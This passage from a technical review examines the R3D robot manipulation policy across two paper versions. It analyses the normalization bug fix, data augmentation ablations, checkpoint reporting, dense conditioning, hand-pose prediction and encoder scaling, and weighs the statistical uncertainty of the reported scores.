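| PointNet, BN | 70 | 56 | 40 | 55.3 |
| PointNet, LN | 72 | 60 | 41 | 57.6 |
| Uni3D, BN | 84 | 60 | 42 | 62.0 |
| Uni3D, LN | 86 | 60 | 48 | 64.7 |
| PointSAM, BN | 94 | 60 | 40 | 64.7 |
| PointSAM, LN | 90 | 58 | 60 | 69.3 |
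| PointSAM, RMSNorm | 90 | 52 | 48 | 63.3 |

PointSAM, the encoder from Point-SAM, did not appear in the April table.

PointNet with BN rose from 1.0% to 55.3%, and Uni3D with BN from 0% to 62.0%. These differences are too large to be due to chance in tests like these. Hong and colleagues state that the comparison otherwise used the same data and training pipeline. That rules out their April explanation as the main cause, because policies that still had BN and were trained the same way now worked.

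The rise in scores also agrees with the code, where the loop skips the running statistics. Putting them back restored the scores of both encoders, which directly supports this explanation. The remaining gap is small. R3D does not report results for PointSAM with BN and the faulty code, so the before-and-after comparison covers two encoders and three tasks.

### Are BN and LN equally good?

Hong and colleagues describe BN and LN as "comparable" after the repair. LN has the higher average with all three encoders, by 2.3 points with PointNet, 2.7 with Uni3D and 4.7 with PointSAM. This is only weak evidence that LN is better, because if the two methods were equally good, LN would still score higher in all three comparisons one time in eight.

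The gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. Each task score probably comes from 50 attempts, since the numbers in the table are even. If so, each of the three gaps has a standard error of about 5 points. With 100 attempts, it would be nearly 4. LN leads by an average of 3.2 points across the three encoders, with a standard error of about 3 points for 50 attempts per score. The results are compatible with both no difference and a real advantage for LN of up to about 9 points.

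The largest gap comes mostly from one task. PointSAM placed the shoe in 60% of attempts with LN and 40% with BN, while BN did slightly better on the other two tasks. With 50 attempts each, a 20-point difference is about two standard errors, which isn't remarkable for the largest of nine comparisons. RMSNorm, which the bug cannot affect, had the lowest average of PointSAM's three methods, so gaps of this size evidently occur for reasons unrelated to running statistics.

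The hammer score for PointNet with LN fell from 79% to 72% between the two versions, although the bug can't affect that policy. That drop is larger than the gap between BN and LN on the hammer task for any encoder. The scores for Uni3D with LN, however, are identical in both versions on all three tasks. The later version probably reuses the April results for that policy, so the comparison with the new BN run may be between policies trained months apart.

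A larger discrepancy appears within the revised version. In the main comparison on RoboTwin, DP3 places the shoe in 58% of attempts, but in the normalization test, DP3 with PointNet and LN places it in 41%. The two policies should be similar, because DP3's own encoder is a simplified PointNet with LN. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap, and the settings probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

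Calling the two methods "comparable" is therefore fair if it means that BN no longer makes policies fail almost completely. The tests are too small to show that they are equal, and someone training a new encoder from scratch would lose nothing by choosing LN.

An encoder pre-trained with BN depends on it, and replacing those layers with LN would disrupt what the encoder has learned. According to Hong and colleagues, most large pre-trained 3D models rely on BN, so the April version's advice to remove BN would have made them awkward to use in a robot policy. With the repaired code, researchers can use them as they are. R3D still uses LN, but Hong and colleagues now say they chose it to match the pre-trained transformer they start from, not because BN fails.

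## What does leaving out data augmentation cost?

Leaving out data augmentation lowers R3D's scores by about 11 percentage points on easy tasks and 21 on hard ones, according to tests that Hong and colleagues added in the revised version of the study. The EMA bug caused the collapse to 0%, not the missing augmentation. Without augmentation, R3D still averages 76% on three easy tasks. The loss looks real, but its size is uncertain because another policy trained without augmentation in the same paper scored about 10 points higher on the tasks both were tested on.

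### Memorising 50 demonstrations

Fifty demonstrations contain thousands of moments, but successive moments look almost the same, and each demonstration starts from only one arrangement of the objects. R3D trains on these demonstrations 1,000 times. With so much repetition, a large network can learn details that identify a particular demonstration, such as the exact colours of a few points, instead of learning where the shoe is.

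Augmentation changes the input slightly every time the network processes it but keeps the demonstrated action the same, so the network can't use the changing details to recognise a demonstration. This only works if the change doesn't affect what the robot should do. For example, the robot should grasp a slightly redder shoe the same way, but it has to reach somewhere else if the shoe is 10 centimetres further left.

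In the April version, Hong and colleagues plotted success rates during training on three tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, moving a card and placing a shoe. Without data augmentation, the rates were lower and fluctuated more strongly, and they fell late in training. The fall is better evidence of overfitting than the fluctuations, because Block and colleagues had found similar fluctuations even in policies trained on plenty of demonstrations.

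DP3 left out augmentation deliberately, although Hong and colleagues describe the lack of it as an overlooked problem. Ze and colleagues wanted to show that 3D input lets a policy generalize without it, and they noted that strong augmentation can also hinder learning. DP3 also takes no colour input, so it couldn't memorise colours. Adding colour lowered its average on six simulated tasks from 78.3% to 72.0%. R3D uses colour, which some tasks require, so it has more to gain from varying it.

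### Reporting the best checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. In both versions, Hong and colleagues blame overfitting for the habit of reporting only a policy's best checkpoints, which hides any later decline in performance.

DP3's scores average the five best checkpoints of each run, so how much the choice of checkpoints can matter depends on how many were tested. On 22 of their 72 simulated tasks, Ze and colleagues trained policies for 3,000 passes through the data and tested them on 20 attempts every 200 passes, which gave about 15 scores to choose from. They trained for only 1,000 passes on the other 50 tasks, which gave about five scores and left little or no choice.

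Suppose a policy's true success rate is 60% at all 15 checkpoints. With 20 attempts per test, each score would have a standard error of 11 points. The five highest scores would average about 71%, and the highest alone would be about 79%. With 100 attempts per test, the top-five average would still be about 65%.

Other papers report checkpoints differently. In *ManiFlow*, Yan and colleagues tested only the final checkpoint on the first version of RoboTwin, but averaged the five best scores on two other benchmarks. *PriorVLA* (2026) reports only the final checkpoint on RoboTwin 2.0, which avoids the bias of selecting the best scores. It uses 300 attempts per task in each setting, giving a standard error of less than 3 percentage points for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

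R3D's own scores also seem to be averages over several checkpoints. The April version has a chart of success rates for decoders of different depths, and according to its caption, each point is an average over five checkpoints. At the depth R3D uses, the success rates are 85% for moving the card, 56% for turning a switch and 87% for placing the shoe, which are exactly R3D's scores in the main results. Neither version identifies the five checkpoints. Averaging the last five would only reduce the noise, but averaging the best five would inflate the scores.

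Choosing the best checkpoints would also hide some of the harm from missing augmentation, because a policy whose performance declines would still be scored at its peak. This might explain a mismatch in the revised version. The training curves show the largest lasting benefit from augmentation on the shoe task, but in the table of scores, augmentation adds only 8 points on that task, compared with 18 on the card task.

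### Shuffling the points before sampling

R3D's training uses five kinds of random change, or transforms. The least obvious one concerns farthest point sampling, the algorithm that thins a point cloud by repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. If the chosen points are p₁, …, p_k, the next one is the point x with the largest value of

min(‖x − p₁‖, …, ‖x − p_k‖),

which is the distance from x to its nearest chosen point.

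For example, the algorithm might choose three points from five on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 centimetres. Starting at 0, it first adds 10, the farthest point. It then adds 6, which is 4 centimetres from its nearest chosen point, while 1 and 2 are only 1 and 2 centimetres from theirs. If it starts at 2 instead, it again adds 10 and then 6, so the sample is {2, 6, 10} rather than {0, 6, 10}.

*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) used this algorithm to choose the centres of neighbourhoods, because it covers a cloud better than random sampling with the same number of points. R3D's encoder uses it to choose the centres of its patches. If the algorithm always starts with the first point in the list, it chooses the same centres each time for the same cloud, and a network can learn to recognise that pattern.

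R3D's training program shuffles the list at every step, so the same moment of a demonstration can produce different patches each time. Ze and colleagues chose farthest point sampling for DP3 partly because it makes the sample less random, but Hong and colleagues deliberately put some of that randomness back.

This may be particularly useful on the real robot, where the software uses farthest point sampling for training but switches to faster uniform sampling when the robot runs. A policy that depended on evenly spread points would then receive point clouds unlike those it had trained on.

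### Changing colours, positions and the number of points

Colour jitter shifts the brightness of the points by up to 0.125 in either direction and multiplies their contrast and saturation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. This discourages the network from relying on exact colours, which depend on the lighting. The jitter doesn't change the hue, so the robot can still tell a blue block from a red one.

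Coordinate noise moves every point by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.002. If the coordinates are in metres, as the study's workspace limits suggest, the standard deviation is 2 millimetres. The noise stops the network from identifying a demonstration by the exact positions of its points, and also prepares it for the errors of real depth cameras. For the real-robot experiments, the team used a separate network to clean the depth images in the training data, but did not use it during the tests, to save time.

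Robot-state noise augmentation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 to the joint positions. If the network can infer from these positions how far a demonstration has progressed, it can replay the next movement without using its view of the scene. Yan and colleagues were also concerned about this, but they train ManiFlow by hiding the joint positions at random instead of adding noise.

If the joint positions are in radians, R3D's noise of 0.0002 is about 0.01 degrees, which would move a gripper by 0.2 millimetres at one metre from the joint. Noise this small seems unlikely to do much to prevent the shortcut.

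For each training example, the last transform draws a random fraction between 0 and 0.8 and removes that share of the points at random. A cloud of 1,024 points is left with about 614 on average and about 205 at minimum. The network therefore can't rely on any particular point being present, or on objects having a certain density of points.

Earlier work supports this method. Qi and colleagues trained networks to recognise object shapes from point clouds with up to 95% of the points removed. One of their designs then lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the test clouds were cut from 1,024 points to 256. A simpler design performed poorly on sparse clouds unless it had been trained this way.

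### What the transforms add

The April version compares only training with and without augmentation. For the revised version, Hong and colleagues tested each transform alone on three Easy and three Hard tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. They also tested the combinations from ManiFlow and FP3, Yang and colleagues' large pre-trained policy. All the scores below come from R3D itself, with only the augmentation changed. They are success rates in percent, and the averages are unweighted means:

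| Augmentation | Hammer, Easy | Card, Easy | Shoe, Easy | Easy average | Hammer, Hard | Lift pot, Hard | Burger and fries, Hard | Hard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 67 | 79 | 76.3 | 15 | 44 | 78 | 45.7 |
| Colour jitter | 87 | 79 | 86 | 84.0 | 27 | 47 | 92 | 55.3 |
| Point removal | 89 | 75 | 81 | 81.7 | 29 | 62 | 83 | 58.0 |
| Shuffled order | 90 | 72 | 83 | 81.7 | 22 | 54 | 79 | 51.7 |
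| Robot-state noise | 86 | 76 | 83 | 81.7 | 23 | 57 | 82 | 54.0 |
| Coordinate noise | 86 | 74 | 83 | 81.0 | 20 | 54 | 85 | 53.0 |
| ManiFlow's combination | 85 | 74 | 82 | 80.3 | 18 | 49 | 82 | 49.7 |
| FP3's combination | 87 | 75 | 85 | 82.3 | 26 | 55 | 90 | 57.0 |
| All five | 91 | 85 | 87 | 87.7 | 37 | 67 | 95 | 66.3 |

Colour jitter is the best single transform on the Easy tasks, and point removal is the best on the Hard ones. Colour jitter may help because it partly imitates the Hard setting's changes in the colour and intensity of the light. Point removal may help because the Hard setting also adds irrelevant objects, which take up some of the 1,024 points and leave fewer for the object that the robot needs. A policy trained with missing points should handle that better. None of the five transforms imitates the changes in table height, because none moves the whole cloud up or down.

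All five together do best on every task. *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) also gives 100 attempts per score as the standard for this benchmark. If that holds here, the gains of 11.3 and 20.7 points each have a standard error of a little over 3 points, so chance in the test attempts is very unlikely to explain either.

The combination also beats point removal, the best single transform over all six tasks, by an average of 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 2. But Hong and colleagues didn't test leaving out just one transform, so the experiments don't show that all five are necessary.

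### How reliable are the smaller differences?

Yang and colleagues describe only one kind of augmentation for FP3, the random removal of up to 80% of the points. The appendix of the revised R3D paper also describes the test of FP3's combination as point removal. The rows for FP3's combination and for point removal should therefore report the same experiment, but their scores differ on five of the six tasks. FP3's combination scores 7 points lower at lifting the pot and 7 points higher with the burger and fries.

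If the settings were the same, these differences are just noise, and about as large as one would expect. Two tests of 100 attempts each typically differ by about 6 points on tasks like these, even if the policies are equally good. Most differences between the single transforms are no larger, so the table is not a reliable way to rank the five.

Hong and colleagues conclude that every transform helps. All five beat the policy without augmentation on all six tasks, but these 30 comparisons aren't independent because they share the same six baseline scores. If the training run without augmentation happened to go badly, every transform would look useful.

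There is some reason to suspect this. Elsewhere in the revised version, Hong and colleagues compare ways of pre-training the encoder, and they state that these policies use no augmentation. The policy with R3D's kind of pre-training scores higher than the baseline on all three tasks that can be matched:

| R3D without augmentation | Card, Easy | Hammer, Hard | Lift pot, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the augmentation test | 67 | 15 | 44 |
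| In the pre-training test | 75 | 24 | 56 |

The average difference is 9.7 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 points for 100 attempts per score. Unlike the finished R3D, the policy in the pre-training test also lacked the extra training objective of predicting the gripper's position and orientation. In another test, adding that objective raised the score for moving the card from 70% to 85%, so leaving it out probably doesn't explain the higher scores. A better training run or a different choice of checkpoints is more plausible, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

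Compared with the higher baseline scores, all five transforms together still gain 10, 13 and 11 points on these tasks, instead of 18, 22 and 23. Little evidence remains that any single transform helps. Of the 15 scores for single transforms, six are higher than this baseline, one is equal and eight are lower. Coordinate noise and shuffling each score below it on all three tasks.

This would also make the result for robot-state noise less puzzling. In the main comparison, noise of perhaps 0.01 degrees in the joint positions appears to add 5 points on Easy tasks and 8 on Hard ones. A weak baseline is a more plausible explanation than such a large effect from so little noise.

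### The dispute with ManiFlow

Hong and colleagues write that Yan and colleagues explicitly argued against certain 3D augmentations. Hong's team says its own experiments don't support that argument, but the two teams were discussing different things.

In the appendix of *ManiFlow*, Yan and colleagues reject only "SE3 spatial augmentation", which means rotating and shifting the whole point cloud as a rigid object. They found that it harmed performance, but gave no scores or explanation. This may be because it breaks the link between the scene and the action. If the augmentation shifts a cup 10 centimetres to the left but leaves the demonstrated movement unchanged, the robot learns to miss the cup.

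None of R3D's five transforms rotates or shifts the whole cloud. Coordinate noise moves each point separately by a few millimetres, which leaves the cup in practically the same place. Hong and colleagues' experiments therefore don't test Yan and colleagues' claim.

The teams largely agree about colour. Yan and colleagues call colour jitter essential on real robots, where it keeps a policy from overfitting to particular lighting. They apply it to a point cloud with a probability of 0.2, using settings of 0.3 for brightness, 0.4 for contrast, 0.5 for saturation and 0.08 for hue. They can't use it in most of their simulated tasks because the point clouds have no colour.

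When Hong and colleagues trained R3D with ManiFlow's combination, it averaged 80.3% on the Easy tasks and 49.7% on the Hard ones. That is better than no augmentation but worse than R3D's own colour jitter alone. The lower scores than with jitter alone may be because four out of five clouds would keep their original colours. The paper doesn't list the exact settings for this test, but it describes the combination as ManiFlow's image and point-cloud augmentation, which probably leaves out the random hiding of joint positions.

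The comparison supports using more augmentation than Yan and colleagues did, at least for R3D. It doesn't show that ManiFlow would improve as much, because its small encoder may be less prone to memorising details.

Without augmentation, R3D scores below ManiFlow. In the study's main comparison, ManiFlow scores 31%, 65% and 72% on the same three Hard tasks, an average of 56.0%. R3D averages 45.7% without augmentation and 49.7% with ManiFlow's combination of transforms. It clearly overtakes ManiFlow only with all five transforms, at 66.3%. R3D without augmentation still trails when the higher scores from the pre-training test are used, averaging 40% on the hammer and pot tasks compared with ManiFlow's 48%.

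On the three Easy tasks, ManiFlow averages 74.7%, slightly below R3D's 76.3% without augmentation. So R3D's lead on these Hard tasks seems to depend on how the team trained it, not on its stronger encoder alone. Separating the two would require results for ManiFlow trained with R3D's five transforms, which neither version of the study reports. Neither version reports results for DP3 with augmentation either, so the drops of 11 and 21 points apply only to R3D, not to DP3, the older policy that Hong and colleagues criticise for leaving augmentation out.

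## How does R3D turn a point cloud into movements?

R3D divides the point cloud into small patches and computes a list of features for each one. A decoder then uses all the lists to turn random numbers into joint commands. In the revised version's tests on five Easy tasks, policies averaged 81.8% with this design, compared with 69.6% when a single pooled list described the whole scene. Training the network to also predict the pose of the robot's hand raised the average to as much as 85.0%, almost entirely because of gains on one task.

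### Input and output

At each moment t, R3D receives an observation O_t, made up of a coloured cloud P_t of N_P points and a joint state q_t, which gives the positions of the robot's joints. The network uses the last T_o observations. In the April version's diagram, T_o is 2, so the network can infer how things are moving from the current and previous observations.

R3D outputs a sequence of T_a actions, each containing a command for every joint. On RoboTwin, its planning horizon is 16 steps, compared with 8 for DP3.

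### From points to patches

R3D's encoder is based on Point-SAM, a network that marks out objects in point clouds. When a user clicks on a point, Point-SAM finds the other points in the same object or part.

The encoder uses farthest point sampling to choose N_C centre points, then groups each centre with its nearest neighbours to form a patch. Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 2, 3, 7 and 8 centimetres, and the algorithm chooses 0, 3 and 8 as centres. With two points per patch, the patches are {0, 2}, {2, 3} and {7, 8}. The point at 2 belongs to two patches, so the encoder processes it twice.

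This overlap can add a lot of computation. *Point-SAM* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used 512 patches of 64 points for a cloud of 10,000 points. With nearest neighbours, the encoder would have to process 32,768 points, more than three times as many as the cloud contains. *Point-SAM* therefore assigned each point only to its nearest centre, which gives {0}, {2, 3} and {7, 8} in the earlier example.

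Hong and colleagues went back to nearest neighbours, which they say suit their smaller point clouds better. They report no scores for this choice, and neither version gives the number or size of the patches.

Next, a small PointNet turns each patch into a list of D numbers, called a token. R3D therefore still pools features, but only within a patch. The encoder adds numbers that represent the position of each patch's centre, so that later layers can use that position.

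### Relating the patches to each other

At this stage, a token describes only its own patch. The encoder's self-attention layers combine it with information from the others. For each pair of tokens i and j, a layer computes a score s_ij for how relevant j is to i. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(s_ij)/(exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iN)).

The layer then computes a weighted sum,

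w_i1 v_1 + … + w_iN v_N,

where v_j is a list of numbers calculated from token j, and uses the result to update token i. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information comes from the first. Training determines how the network calculates the scores and the lists.

After several such layers, the token for a kettle's handle can also contain information about the rest of the kettle and the stove. Hong and colleagues initialize these layers with weights from an image network, then pre-train the encoder on 3D segmentation.

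The encoder outputs one token per patch, for N_C tokens in total. The notation is inconsistent, because the description of the decoder has N_P tokens per observation, which would mean one per point.

### Denoising the actions

The decoder is a Diffusion Transformer, a design from image generation. Like DP3's decoder, it turns random numbers, a^(K), into actions, a^(0), in K steps. Ze and colleagues write one step of this process for DP3 in a form that also fits R3D:

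a^(k−1) = α_k(a^(k) − γ_k ε_θ(a^(k), k, O)) + σ_k z.

Here ε_θ is the noise that the network predicts from the current sequence, the step number k and the observations O. z is fresh random noise, and a fixed schedule sets α_k, γ_k and σ_k. DP3 uses 100 noise levels in training but 10 steps on the robot. Neither version of the R3D study reports how many steps R3D uses.

To make each prediction, R3D's decoder converts every noisy action into a token. It also uses the encoder's tokens and one token for each joint state. Extra numbers mark the moment each token belongs to, and a token at the front of the action sequence represents k, which indicates how much noise remains.

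R3D's decoder has four blocks, and each applies attention twice. Self-attention passes information between the action tokens, which helps the movements fit together. Cross-attention then passes information from the observation tokens to the action tokens. It uses the same formula, but i is now an action and j is part of the observation. For example, an action that closes the gripper could give most of its weight to patches around the kettle's handle, while a later action gives more to the stove. After the last block, a small network converts the action tokens back into actions.

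The weights can change from step to step as the actions become less noisy. The encoder's output doesn't depend on the actions, so the encoder needs to run only once per observation.

Hong and colleagues note in the April version that Point-SAM works in a similar way, with a user's clicks in place of the actions. But Point-SAM also passes information from the clicks back to the point cloud, while R3D's decoder leaves the scene tokens unchanged.

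### How DP3 describes the scene

DP3's decoder is a convolutional network that processes neighbouring actions in the sequence together. It receives the scene as a single pooled vector. At each layer, the decoder uses this vector, the joint state and the step number to compute a scale γ and a shift β, then replaces its intermediate values x with γx + β, a method called FiLM.

Pooling can give different scenes the same vector. Suppose one scene has two patches with the features (2, 9) and (7, 3), and another has patches with (7, 9) and (2, 3). Taking the largest value of each feature gives (7, 9) for both, which loses the information about which values came from the same patch. Training can produce features that avoid some of these collisions, but everything the decoder needs still has to fit into one vector. R3D's decoder instead receives the patches separately, a design Hong and colleagues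 call dense conditioning.

Keeping the tokens separate hasn't always worked better. In *The Ingredients for Robotic Diffusion Transformers*, Dasari, Mees and colleagues (2024) blamed ordinary cross-attention for the unstable training of earlier robot diffusion transformers. They replaced it with adaLN, which averages the encoder's tokens and uses the result to scale and shift the decoder's values, much as FiLM does.

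Their policy averaged 60% on three real two-armed tasks. The original Diffusion Policy transformer, which uses cross-attention, scored 0% on all of them.

That comparison was between complete image-based policies, so the difference may not be due to cross-attention alone. But the comparison does show that a decoder can perform well with an average of the tokens. Hong and colleagues don't discuss this result or report a test of adaLN in R3D.

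### Predicting the pose of the hand

R3D controls the robot through its joints, but success usually depends on where the hand ends up. The joint angles determine the hand's pose, meaning its position and orientation, through a calculation called forward kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of lengths l₁ and l₂ and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the position of the hand is

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

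y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

If both links are half a metre long and the arm is stretched out, an error of 0.01 radians at the shoulder moves the hand by 1 centimetre. The same error at the elbow moves it by half a centimetre. A training objective that measures only joint errors penalises both errors equally, while one that also measures the hand's pose penalises the shoulder error more.

R3D therefore has a second set of T_a action tokens for the hand. Each token represents a hand pose as seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation. The decoder removes noise from both sets together. The correct poses can be calculated from the demonstrations, so nobody has to collect more data. The robot carries out only the joint commands.

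A mask in the self-attention layers lets information flow from the joint tokens to the hand tokens but not back. Hong and colleagues write that this keeps the extra task from interfering with joint control. The mask does prevent a bad hand prediction from directly changing the joint commands. But both tasks train the same encoder and decoder, so errors in the hand prediction also change how the network computes the joint tokens. Through this shared training, the extra task can improve joint control, but it could also make it worse.

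### What each part contributes

The revised version tests both ideas on the five Easy tasks. All the policies below use a pre-trained encoder, and the weight is the importance of the hand's pose in training relative to the joint commands. The scores are success rates in percent:

| Policy | Place shoe | Move card | Hit block with hammer | Turn switch | Open microwave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
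| Pooled features | 60 | 76 | 86 | 28 | 98 | 69.6 |
| Dense conditioning | 92 | 70 | 94 | 54 | 99 | 81.8 |
| Dense, hand weight 0.1 | 89 | 85 | 97 | 54 | 100 | 85.0 |
| Dense, hand weight 0.5 | 85 | 82 | 94 | 51 | 100 | 82.4 |
| Dense, hand weight 1 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 56 | 100 | 83.8 |

Dense conditioning raised the average score by 12.2 points. If each score comes from 100 attempts, the standard error of that difference is a little over 2 points, so the gain is too large to come from chance in the test attempts. Nearly all of it came from two tasks, placing the shoe (up 32 points) and turning the switch (up 26). Both plausibly require the robot to locate a small part of an object precisely. The microwave task was too easy to show a difference.

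The success rate for moving the card fell from 76% to 70%, but 6 points is about one standard error for a single task, so this is weak evidence that dense conditioning is harmful.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from dense conditioning alone. Neither version explains how the pooled policy passes its single vector to the decoder. If that policy also used a decoder like DP3's, the comparison changed both the decoder and the conditioning. The pre-training may also favour dense conditioning, because segmentation teaches the encoder to produce useful features for separate patches. Without pre-training, the policy with dense conditioning placed the shoe in only 60% of attempts, the same as the pre-trained policy with pooled features, so the improvement on that task seems to need both dense conditioning and pre-training.

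The evidence for the hand-pose task is much weaker. Adding the task raised the average by 2.0 points at equal weight and 3.2 points at a weight of 0.1, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Hong and colleagues stress that the policies did better at every weight they tried than at a weight of zero, where the average was 82.0%. But the lead was only 0.4 points at a weight of 0.5, and all three policies were compared with the same baseline.

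Almost all of the improvement comes from the card-moving task. On the other four tasks, dense conditioning alone averaged 84.8%, and adding the hand-pose task gave 85.0%, 82.5% and 83.5% at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Results on the shoe-placing task got slightly worse at every weight.

The gain on the card task may be real, since the policy scored between 82% and 85% at each of the three weights. But the 70% score without the hand-pose task could be unusually low. In the pre-training test, the policy without augmentation also lacked that task, and it scored 75%. Against that score, the gain would be 7 to 10 points instead of 12 to 15.

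### Who introduced dense conditioning?

The two versions report the same scores for the four tasks they share in this comparison. The April version leaves out the microwave task, so its averages are 62.5% for pooled features, 77.5% for dense conditioning and 79.75% with the hand-pose task at equal weight.

The authors' description of the design changed more. In April, Hong and colleagues proposed a "novel" architecture and called preserving spatial detail a "key contribution". They called the hand-pose task a "free lunch", though they described its benefit as modest. In the revised version, they call the architecture "a synthesis of established components". They credit dense conditioning to recent policies such as ManiFlow and FP3, and say they are testing it, not claiming it as their own.

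Crediting FP3 with dense conditioning is questionable. Yang and colleagues write that they chose adaLN over cross-attention for FP3 to make training more stable, citing Dasari and colleagues. If FP3 uses the same form of adaLN as Dasari and colleagues, its decoder receives an average of the tokens, which is closer to pooling than to dense conditioning.

ManiFlow's decoder is much closer to R3D's. Seven months before the April version, *ManiFlow* described a decoder whose action tokens receive the unpooled point features through cross-attention. The main difference is that each point-cloud token in ManiFlow describes one point, while R3D's tokens describe whole patches and include information from the rest of the scene. Both policies use dense conditioning, so dense conditioning alone can't explain why R3D scores higher.

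## Do larger and pre-trained networks help once the faults are fixed?

Pre-training the encoder helps if the training task suits robot control. A larger encoder of the same kind helps only with dense point clouds. With 1,024 points, R3D averaged 83.8% with its smallest encoder and 73.0% with its largest. Even the smallest did far better than PointNet, so a different kind of encoder can help when a larger one doesn't. Decoders with more than four blocks bring no clear benefit.

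### A better kind of encoder

With the repaired code and Layer Normalization, DP3 scored 7 points higher with Uni3D than with PointNet, and 12 points higher with PointSAM. In the revised version of the R3D study, Hong and colleagues also gave R3D a light PointNet encoder like ManiFlow's, kept the rest of the pipeline and trained on three Easy tasks (moving the card, placing the shoe and turning the switch). With a four-block decoder, this policy averaged 47.7%, compared with 76.0% for R3D's own encoder.

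If "the rest of the pipeline" includes the five augmentation transforms, augmentation alone isn't enough for a PointNet policy to match R3D on these tasks. ManiFlow itself averages 57.7% on them.

The type of encoder probably accounts for only part of the 28-point gap. R3D's encoder was pre-trained on 3D segmentation, while the PointNet was presumably trained from scratch. Without that pre-training or the hand-pose task, R3D's transformer averaged 57.7% on the same three tasks. That is 10 points above PointNet, with a standard error of about 4 points for 100 attempts per score. PointNet may also have received less input, because the study's settings for ManiFlow give its encoder 128 points instead of 1,024.

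Jia and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect more cleanly by keeping the policy fixed and changing only the point-cloud encoder on 16 tasks from RoboCasa, a household kitchen simulator. Their own encoder, which arranges the points in a grid like the pixels of an image, clearly beat a PointNet-style encoder modelled on DP3's.

### A larger encoder of the same kind

R3D's encoder comes in three sizes: tiny (53 megabytes), small (115 megabytes) and base (366 megabytes). At four bytes per parameter, that is about 13, 29 and 92 million parameters. Even the tiny encoder is nearly a hundred times as large as the PointNet that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2024.

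Both versions of the study report the same average success rates over five Easy tasks, in percent:

| Points | Demonstrations per task | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 95.3 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| 8,192 | 50 | 68.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 |

With 1,024 points and 50 demonstrations, the tiny encoder leads the small one by 7.0 percentage points and the base one by 10.8. If each task score comes from 100 attempts, both differences have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The actual error from testing may be smaller. Five whole-number percentages can't average 95.3 or 86.5, which suggests that the team averaged several tests per task.

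Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Most of the tiny encoder's lead came from placing the shoe and hitting the block, while the small encoder did better at moving the card (92% compared with 85%). But the tiny encoder was also ahead with 100 and 200 demonstrations, which required new training runs, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

More demonstrations hardly helped the larger encoders catch up. The tiny encoder led the base encoder by 10.8 points with 50 demonstrations, 8.8 with 100 and 9.6 with 200. If the larger encoders had done worse because they overfit, the gap should have narrowed, since 50 demonstrations are few for a large network. The base encoder even fell further behind in relative failure rate, failing 1.7 times as often as the tiny one with 50 demonstrations and more than five times as often with 200.

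The larger encoders may need far more than 200 demonstrations, or they may have another problem. All three went through 40 passes of segmentation training before learning any robot task, but neither version reports how well each learned to segment or whether the team adjusted the learning rate for each size. A poorly trained large encoder could score the same as one that is too large for the task.

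More demonstrations made a bigger difference than encoder size. Even the base encoder did slightly better with 100 demonstrations than the tiny one did with 50.

### More points in the cloud

The order changes when the point cloud has 8,192 points. The small encoder leads the tiny one by 13.8 points, but its 1.6-point lead over the base encoder could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues conclude in both the April and revised versions that the encoder should grow with the density of the point cloud.

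The scores fit that rule, but they cover only two densities, and the reversal comes mostly from the tiny encoder getting worse. With denser point clouds, it lost 15.8 points and did worse on all five tasks, while the small encoder gained 5.0 points and the base encoder 7.2. Too little capacity would explain why the tiny encoder didn't improve, but it is a weaker explanation for such a large loss. The loss could also come from the separate pre-training that each encoder received at each density.

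The best average with dense clouds was 81.8%, compared with 83.8% for the tiny encoder with sparse ones. Using eight times as many points and a larger encoder therefore brought no improvement on these tasks. The simulator's clean point clouds may already contain what the policy needs at 1,024 points. Ze and colleagues similarly found that adding points helped their humanoid robot only up to a certain number.

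Dense point clouds may be more useful outside the simulator, because real cameras are noisy and real objects can have thin parts, such as a kettle's handle. Hong and colleagues used 8,192 points on their real robot but didn't compare densities or encoder sizes there. They wrote in April that the robot used the tiny encoder, then named the small one in the revised version with identical success rates, so it isn't clear which encoder it used and the results can't support either size.

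### Does size help other robot policies?

In *EmbodiedMAE*, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite trend. They trained a giant encoder on 76,000 robot demonstrations to fill in hidden parts of colour images, depth maps and point clouds, then trained three smaller encoders to imitate it. Policies improved with encoder size, though the two middle sizes performed about the same.

This is weak evidence about point clouds, because the size comparison appears to have used only colour images. Dong and colleagues' point-cloud policies did worse than their image-only ones on real robots, and they blamed sensor noise. They also cited DP3 for the claim that advanced 3D encoders can do worse than very simple networks, so the old result was still influencing explanations a year later.

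Larger encoders don't reliably help with images either. *SPA* (2024) reports that an image encoder with 6 billion parameters did no better on robot benchmarks than a 300-million-parameter version, and did worse on some.

FP3 is still the clearest case for large 3D networks. Yang and colleagues report that making the model larger helped its performance. They used 4,000 points per camera and first trained the whole policy on 60,000 demonstrations, 300 times the maximum in R3D's size test. Large encoders may help at that scale, even though R3D's results with 50 to 200 demonstrations show no sign of it.

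### Three ways to pre-train an encoder

Pre-training gives an encoder useful features before it processes any robot demonstrations. In the revised version, Hong and colleagues compare three pre-training tasks.

Point-SAM's task is segmentation, which means marking out a clicked object or part. Training compares the network's predictions with human or synthetic labels. To succeed, the network has to give different features to a mug's handle and the table behind it, even though their points are close together. A robot needs the same distinction to grasp the handle.

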